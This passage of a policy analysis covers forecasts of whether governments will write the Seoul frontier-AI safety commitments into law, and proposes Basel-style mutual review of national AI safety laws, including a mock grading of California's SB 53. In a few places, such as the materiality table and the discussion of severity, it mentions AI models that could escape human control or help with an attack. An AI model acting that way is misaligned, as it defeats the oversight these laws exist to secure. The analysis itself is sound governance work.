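|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | No audit required, or the developer may decline one | 60% |
| Incident reporting | No duty to report serious incidents to an authority | 30% |
| Threshold | Set above the EU's 10²⁵ operations | 75% |
| Penalties | Largest fine below 1% of a leading developer's turnover | 75% |

The audit figure is lower than the one Laplace's rule gives because opinion has moved toward outside testing. Two leading developers backed the Illinois law, and all three federal bills provide for testing by someone other than the developer. California, New York and South Korea all chose 10²⁶ as their threshold, and a new legislature will probably copy the more common number.

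Penalties are cut most easily because the public rarely notices them. New York's legislature voted for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and the version negotiated with the governor cut this to $1 million. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

California's penalty could also make safety frameworks vaguer. It applies when a company violates its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Many frameworks already rely on phrases such as "may consider", and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the legal meaning of a violation is still unclear.

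These are departures from the strictest existing laws, which go further than the Seoul text. So a law could depart in several of these ways and still faithfully implement what the companies promised.

### Checking the method against the Seoul deadline

The companies' promise to publish frameworks before the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 is a useful test because it had a deadline and the result is known. It is also an easier case than national adoption, because a company can act without a legislature.

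By September 2024, only four companies had published a framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Three of them were among the sixteen original signatories, and the other thirteen signatories had five months left to publish theirs. A few months before final Basel III was due, eight of about twenty separate banking rulebooks contained the revised credit-risk weights. A forecaster using that record might have given each remaining company a 40% chance of publishing on time.

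By METR's count in March 2025, seven of the thirteen had published: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. That is 54%, or 46% without xAI, whose document was a draft in a file dated 20 February. The 40% forecast based on banking was somewhat too low, but it was far closer than the 100% we would get by assuming that all thirteen would keep their promise.

Forecasters usually score themselves with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecast of 50% every time scores 0.25. A forecast of 40% for each company scores (7 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4²) ÷ 13, or 0.27.

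| Forecast for the thirteen companies | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for each | 0.38 |
| 40% for each | 0.27 |
| 50% for each | 0.25 |
| 80% for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, 40% for the others | 0.19 |

The banking figure alone did slightly worse than a coin toss. The last forecast did better by separating the companies. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on such frameworks, and a forecaster could have known this in 2024. But picking the right predictor is easy once the answer is known, so the 0.19 shows only how much a good adjustment could have helped.

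The constant-rate model fails this test more clearly. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, which suggests a rush before the deadline like the one in banking. Seven of thirteen companies published in five months. At that rate, about three quarters of the remaining companies would have published by December 2025, but none did. A forecaster should expect the rate to fall sharply after a deadline passes without consequences, which is partly why the estimates are low for countries that have so far done nothing, such as India.

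A forecast's score also depends on whose count is used. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked whether the sixteen original signatories had met every part of the promise and found that six had. By METR's looser count, ten had published. A forecaster who gave each of the sixteen a 90% chance of keeping the promise would score 0.31 on METR's count and 0.51 on the Midas Project's.

### Markets and other published forecasts

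Published forecasts of AI regulation mostly concern the United States, and none of those below asks about quite the same thing.

| Forecast | Probability | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulation becomes law in 2026 (Kalshi) | 32% | March 2026 |
| AI safety bill enacted before 2027 (Polymarket) | 28% | May 2026 |
| The same Polymarket question | 9% | Early June 2026 |
| AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 (Metaculus) | 21% | July 2026 |

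The published forecasts are higher than the 5% given here for the end of 2027, even though their deadline is a year earlier, because their questions are easier to satisfy. The Kalshi market shown on Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* would pay out on a law that only barred language models from some uses, such as dealing with customers. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which drew 820 forecasters, includes executive orders. Either could resolve as a yes without any duty concerning severe risks. A law could also be signed in time for these questions but not take effect for another 18 months.

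Market prices also need enough money behind them. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* showed a price of 28% after about $98,000 of trading. A few weeks later, ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* showed 9% for the same market after about $99,000. A little over $1,000 of trades at most had moved the price by 19 points, so neither number deserves much weight. If nobody signs such a bill by 31 December, the first price will have a Brier score of 0.08 and the second 0.01. The 2025 version resolved as a no, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*

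The RAND Forecasting Initiative wrote its own question about federal legislation more carefully. In the background notes, it explains that a law against publishing fake intimate images and a bill to fund a national research resource do not directly regulate AI systems or their development. Without such a note, forecasters who expect the same bills to pass can still give different probabilities because they disagree about which ones count.

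### Common mistakes

**A forecast shouldn't count endorsements as adoption.** Under a recent White House accord, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Although the dates are specific and the government published them, the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so they count only as an endorsement on the adoption ladder. The accord might make a law more likely by getting companies used to audits, or less likely by giving opponents a reason to wait. It isn't obvious which, so the forecast doesn't adjust for it.

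Treating countries as independent understates the chance that all of them have the duty or that none does. Multiplying the 2030 figures for the United States, Britain and Japan gives a 5% chance of all three and a 19% chance of none. But the British and Japanese estimates depend on what the United States does. Using the conditional figures, the chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 9%, and the chance of none is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 29%. A government planning its own rules should care about both outcomes.

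Forecasts should allow for repeal, which adoption tables tend to miss because they record only when a rule starts. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports a Future of Life Institute study that found the largest developers have weakened key safety promises as their models have grown more powerful. Laws are harder to undo, but small annual risks add up. If the chance of repeal is 2% a year for the EU and 3% for South Korea, the chance that at least one of them has dropped the duty by the end of 2030 is about 19%. A forecaster should therefore recheck settled cases at every date, including whether the text still contains the duty that counted as adoption.

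## Setting up mutual assessment of AI safety rules

Governments do not yet review one another's AI safety laws the way Basel Committee members review one another's bank rules. Several schemes monitor AI in other ways, mostly by examining companies. These schemes have already had problems with vague questions, secret evidence and a shortage of experts, so anyone designing a review of governments can learn from them.

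### What the existing schemes have produced

**Company reports.** The G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, to monitor its Hiroshima code of conduct. Since February 2025 companies have been able to answer 39 questions about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Nobody verifies the reports, and the OECD says that it does not endorse or certify the companies it lists (CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*).

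The reports are also hard to compare. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 of them, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole company's practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one was mainly about models. Researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed scoring the reports but met objections.

A simpler version of the questionnaire came out in May 2026. OECD (2026) lists more than fifty organisations that have pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google had pledged to take part in the first round but are not on the new list, though they can still submit reports.

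The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members agreed on the new name in San Diego and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026).

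In a pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three public tests on a Meta model and recorded where their methods differed (International Network of AI Safety Institutes). A later exercise examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages (Australian government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Another tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information (Australian government, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Nine members took part in each of these two exercises, but the United States took part in neither. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026) issued a best-practice document for outside evaluators. This work improves testing methods, but the network doesn't grade companies or countries.

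Independent researchers use scorecards to rate the safety frameworks that companies publish. In the study of twelve companies mentioned earlier, the median score was about 18%. Companies can't edit the scores, but the researchers see only what a company has chosen to publish.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR what it called employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*,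 2026).

METR's previous review had looser terms. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, so readers got METR's conclusion without much of the evidence. METR could, however, disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

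OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but thinks the pilot may satisfy the weaker White House accord.

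| Scheme | Who reports | Who checks | What becomes public | Who can withhold information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD questionnaire | Companies | Nobody | The companies' answers | Companies, by leaving it out |
| NAAIMES joint tests | Government institutes | The institutes compare one another's methods | Methods and findings | The institutes |
| Scorecards | Independent researchers | The same researchers | Scores and reasons | Companies, by not publishing it |
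| METR at Anthropic | METR | METR | Risk assessments | Anthropic, in set categories |
| OpenAI pilots | Four outside groups | The same groups | Each group's findings | OpenAI, if confidential |

Evaluators inside a company can find things that a reader of public documents can't, but they need the company's permission to be there. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers and had sought significant control over what those reviewers publish. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing.

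None of these schemes would show whether a government's law contains the severe-risk duty, because the best-scoring company could be based in a country with no AI law. A review on the RCAP model would compare each law with an agreed text, so these schemes could supply evidence for it but not replace it.

### Scope and self-assessment

The participating governments would need a text to compare their laws with. They could adopt the Seoul commitments by making a new agreement that their own laws should require at least what the companies promised.

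A mutual assessment could cover a country's whole body of AI law or only the severe-risk duty. A broad review could find safeguards or conflicts in other statutes, but a narrow one is quicker and produces results that reviewers can compare across countries. The narrow review seems better for a first round, as long as assessors may look at other statutes that contain part of the duty. In federations, assessors should grade national and state laws separately.

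The Seoul text is vague in places, and the Basel Committee has a procedure that would help. Assessors can set aside an unclear passage and ask the Committee to interpret it. The answer doesn't change grades already published. If AI assessors set aside so many passages that the grades are based on only a few clear ones, governments should rewrite the standard before reviewing anyone else.

For the self-assessment, the responsible ministry could fill in the comparison alone, or companies and civil society groups could comment on its answers. The ministry knows the law best but has a reason to overlook gaps. A short period for outside comments would add little work. The OECD's experience suggests that open questions produce answers nobody can compare, so the form should require the exact article of law that meets each requirement. If ministries cite speeches and voluntary guidelines, or assessors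 keep finding gaps in answers marked "compliant", the self-assessment isn't working.

### Finding enough assessors

The assessors could come from other governments, from the NAAIMES institutes or from independent groups such as METR. Government lawyers can read a statute but may not know whether a missing test matters. Institute staff are more likely to know that. Independent groups also have technical experience, but many work with the companies whose obligations they would be judging.

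A team of five could consist of a leader from another government, two lawyers and two technical experts from the institutes. Independent groups could give evidence but not vote on the grade. Each assessor should disclose recent work for AI companies, and none should come from the country under review.

NAAIMES has ten members but nine sets of rules, because France follows EU law. If each review took five people six months and every jurisdiction had one review every three years, the programme would need 7.5 person-years of work a year. By comparison, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a single pilot that sends six people to OpenAI for four months, or two person-years. The work of reviewing laws is therefore manageable, but the technical experts will be hard to get. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building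 evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That may eventually train more experts, but until then it will increase competition for existing ones.

The Basel Committee's secretariat keeps a roster of experts and regularly asks members to update it. An AI secretariat could do the same and train lawyers to handle the simpler components. If the same few people appear on every team, the programme is short of assessors even if its reports come out on time.

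### Setting the cut-off date

A single cut-off date for all countries would make their grades easy to compare, but it would favour those whose legislatures happened to be sitting. Separate dates are fairer and spread out the assessors' work. They also still let each country see its provisional grades privately, which seems to have prompted many of the corrections in banking.

Countries need more time at this stage to amend AI laws. The three-month extension in Basel reviews is often long enough for a regulator but rarely for a parliament. A country that has already introduced an amending bill could have until the end of the legislative session, up to a limit of nine months. That limit is too generous if countries keep asking for extensions and their bills then fail.

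Reviewers must also decide whether to publish the provisional grades countries had before making corrections. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report, one on the original text and one that accounted for changes it expected the company to make. If an AI review did this for governments, forecasters could see what a country does when nobody is checking, but officials would lose the chance to fix an embarrassing gap quietly. Releasing the provisional grades a year after the final ones would keep most of both benefits.

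### Materiality without a capital ratio

A Basel assessor can often estimate how much a lenient rule raises banks' capital ratios. For AI, assessors need some other way to tell a serious gap from a trivial one. There are at least three candidates:

- **Compute covered.** The share of the computing power used to train frontier models that went into models covered by the law.
- **Developers covered.** The share of frontier developers that have to follow the law.
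- **Severity of the uncovered risk.** How much harm could result from the part of the standard that the law leaves out.

Suppose a country has five frontier developers, which account for 60%, 20%, 15%, 3% and 2% of its frontier training compute. Models that the companies use only internally account for 30% of the total. The country's law might have any of the gaps below.

| Gap in the law | Compute left out | Developers left out | Severity |
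|---|---|---|---|
| Exempts the two smallest developers | 5% | 40% | Limited, unless one of them catches up |
| Exempts models used only inside a company | 30% | 0% | Significant: such models could still escape or help with an attack |
| Doesn't mention loss of human control | 0% | 0% | Severe: no developer has to manage the risk |

The small-company exemption looks like the worst gap if we count developers, and the internal-use exemption does if we measure compute. Neither measure captures the last gap, which still leaves every developer and model subject to the law.

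Compute has the advantage of giving more weight to the developers that do the most training. However, companies treat the figures as secret, and Anthropic cites compute as an example of commercially sensitive information. Developers could confidentially give the assessors a range, such as "10% to 20% of the national total". More fundamentally, compute will become a weaker indicator of risk as training becomes more efficient.

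Assessors can count developers from public information, so this measure is the easiest to check. But it gives a start-up the same weight as OpenAI, and the result depends on which firms count as frontier developers. A government could improve its score by leaving small firms off the list.

Severity is closest to the purpose of the rules, but it is also the hardest to measure. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether a more capable AI system would try to escape human control, so a number for severity would be largely made up. Assessors can still answer simpler questions: which severe risk the gap affects, whether another rule covers it, and whether a company could avoid the duty without breaking the law.

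Severity should probably set a preliminary grade, which the other two measures could only lower. A missing formality would count as limited, the absence of one safeguard among several as significant, and a severe risk that no rule covers as severe. A law that left out more than a tenth of training compute could get no better than "largely compliant", and one that left out more than a third no better than "partially non-compliant". These cut-offs are judgements, and governments should revise them once they have graded a few laws.

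The developer count would serve mainly as a warning. If many developers are exempt but use little compute, assessors should ask whether any of them could reach the frontier within three years, the period Basel assessors use.

Assessors of AI safety rules should also consider related gaps together, as Basel assessors do with deviations that affect the output floor. Measuring each gap separately would miss their combined effect. A failure may still come to light if a law requires either outside audits or incident reports, but it could stay hidden if the law requires neither.

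The materiality method needs testing before anyone relies on it. Two teams could grade the same law independently. If their grades often differ by more than one level, the definitions are too loose.

### Grades and missing rules

The AI programme could keep the four RCAP grades, publish only component grades, or give each country a score out of 100. A score would look more precise than it was. Component grades contain the most information, but ministers and journalists are more likely to notice an overall grade. It makes sense to publish both and to keep RCAP's guidance that the overall grade should be at most one notch above the worst component.

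The Basel Committee also sends draft reports to its policy group without the grades. The group can discuss whether the assessors applied the method correctly, but it can't easily dispute their work just because it dislikes a grade. An AI programme should copy this. If nearly every law gets the top grade while assessors keep listing serious gaps, countries are probably bargaining over the grades.

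A country with no law could either be graded "non-compliant" automatically or be listed as "not yet assessed". The automatic grade removes the advantage of doing nothing, but a government that prefers voluntary cooperation, such as Japan's, might refuse to join. The automatic grade should therefore apply only after a date that the country has accepted. If many governments passed very short laws just before that date, this would suggest that they were passing them to avoid the grade.

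### Publication and follow-up

Reviews of laws involve fewer secrets than reviews of companies, because the laws are public. Secrecy becomes a problem when assessors use compute figures, unpublished incidents or evidence from evaluators inside a company. Assessors could publish everything or only their conclusions. Full publication would let outsiders check the reasoning, but companies would then share less. Reuters notes that the evidence needed to judge risk can overlap with what a company regards as crucial intellectual property.

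METR's current arrangement at Anthropic is a good starting point. A government could request redactions only in categories set in advance, and the assessors could say whether each one was justified and whether it affected a grade. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI also lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. As in the Basel reviews, the country under review should have no vote on the report. When a grade depends mainly on redacted evidence, the assessors should say so prominently in the report. If this happens often, the redaction categories are too broad.

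Follow-up reviews on fixed dates are predictable, but a law can become outdated between them. A better plan is a full review every three years and a short check every year, with an extra review if a court suspends the law or a new kind of model falls outside it.

Under the current Basel procedure, a country that has changed its rules can ask for a better grade before its next review. If the Committee agrees, it publishes the new report alongside the old one. This rewards countries for correcting their rules, but no country will ask for a worse grade, so an AI secretariat should be able to reopen a review itself. If grades only rise between full reviews, follow-up is missing laws that have weakened or become outdated.

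### A mock review of California's law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, suits a trial assessment because it resembles the companies' Seoul promises and has been in force since January 2026. The grades below apply to the text signed in September 2025.

| Part of the Seoul commitments | What the California law requires | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of frontier developers | A safety framework from developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations | Largely compliant |
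| Assessing severe risks | Assessments of catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Compliant |
| Setting thresholds and reducing risk | A framework that describes both | Largely compliant |
| Stopping if the risk stays too high | No direct duty | Partially non-compliant |
| Informing the public and involving outsiders | Public frameworks and reports on new models | Compliant |

**Coverage.** The Seoul text applies regardless of revenue, but two of the eleven American companies in the Seoul group, Inflection and Magic, probably earn too little for the law's framework duty to apply. The law therefore covers at most nine of the eleven, or 82%, though these nine almost certainly account for nearly all of the group's training compute. If training efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, far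 below the threshold. The grade is "largely compliant" because the biggest developers will probably still have models above the threshold, but the next review should recheck this.

**Risk assessment.** Large developers have to assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe and publish a summary of the assessment when they release a new model. They also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't specifically require tests during training, but the Seoul text asks for these only "as appropriate". The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Seoul text doesn't define severe risk, so assessors would refer the question of what counts as severe to the governments that set the standard.

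The companies promised to say what level of risk would be intolerable. California requires developers to set thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities and describe how they will reduce the risks, but it doesn't require them to call any level of risk intolerable. This difference has limited effect as long as developers connect each threshold to strong safeguards.

California's law leaves out the Seoul promise to hold back a model in the extreme case. A developer has to review its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but it can release the model whatever the results. If its framework includes a promise to hold back a model, the state can penalise it for breaking that promise. But the developer can leave the promise out, or remove it later and publish a reason. The largest developers have already weakened some of their safety promises, so a conservative assessor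 would treat this gap as significant.

**Transparency.** Developers may redact trade secrets and security information if they explain why, and the Seoul text has a similar exception. They must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. This matches the Seoul text, under which companies should explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". The duty to report serious incidents goes beyond the Seoul commitments, so it earns no credit.

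The overall grade would be "partially non-compliant", because the promise to stop matters most when the other safeguards have failed, and California lets each developer decide whether to make it. The one-notch guidance would also allow "largely compliant", and a team that looked mainly at compute would probably choose that grade. A more lenient team could reasonably argue that any developer whose framework contains the promise is bound by it for now.

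An amendment would raise the overall grade to "largely compliant" if it required each framework to include a condition under which the developer will stop, and barred developers from dropping that condition for a model that has already met it. Only the legislature could pass such an amendment, so California would need the longer extension described above.

Federal pre-emption wouldn't lower the grade unless it had happened by the cut-off date. Basel assessors ignore possible future changes to the law, but they can mention special features as "observations", which don't affect the grade. The report could describe the threat of pre-emption in an observation. The federal government would have a separate entry, marked "not yet assessed" until it accepted a date for enacting the duty.

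### The United States and China

Mutual assessment has little value if it covers every country except the two with most of the leading developers. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares groups of countries that could write standards. It rates the Seoul Declaration signatories high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. Adding China would increase legitimacy and maintain the level of expertise but slow the work. A global body would be the most legitimate but the slowest, with the least expertise.

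A review programme could start with willing members of NAAIMES and let the others join later. The programme would matter more if the United States and China joined, but waiting for them might mean it never begins. Starting early would also give governments time to fix problems with the method while little depends on it.

The Chinese and American governments could both send observers to the first round, but only countries that accept a review of their own rules should help decide grades. China has already undergone such a review in banking and corrected about 90 problems, so its participation is possible. Limiting the review to the text of laws would also let Chinese and American officials take part without seeing each other's technical secrets.

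If either government refuses a review, a team can still compare that government's published rules with the standard. The team should label its report unofficial because it would lack the government's explanations and confidential data. If neither government has accepted a review after two rounds, the programme will be useful mainly to countries that regulate foreign developers.

### Rules that exist only on paper

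RCAP reviewers don't check what banks do, and AI reviewers who copied them would give a good grade to a well-written law even if nobody enforced it. AI reviewers could include enforcement in the main grade or grade it separately, as the FATF does. A separate grade is better because poor enforcement can't then be masked by a high mark for the law, and because judging enforcement takes different evidence.

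Assessors reviewing California could choose three large developers and compare each one's framework with what it published about its latest model. They could ask the attorney general how many possible violations the office had examined and how many of its staff understood the technical evidence. Where outside evaluators work inside a company, the assessors could ask them whether its public documents match its practices. METR found such a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports, which nobody could have found from the public report alone.

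The evaluators' contracts might prevent them from answering assessors' questions. A government can solve this by giving its regulator the power to appoint evaluators and receive their full findings. Until it does, assessors should record "not verified" instead of giving a grade for enforcement. New regulators need time to start work, but if one can't point to a single request, investigation or correction after two years, the rule probably isn't being enforced.
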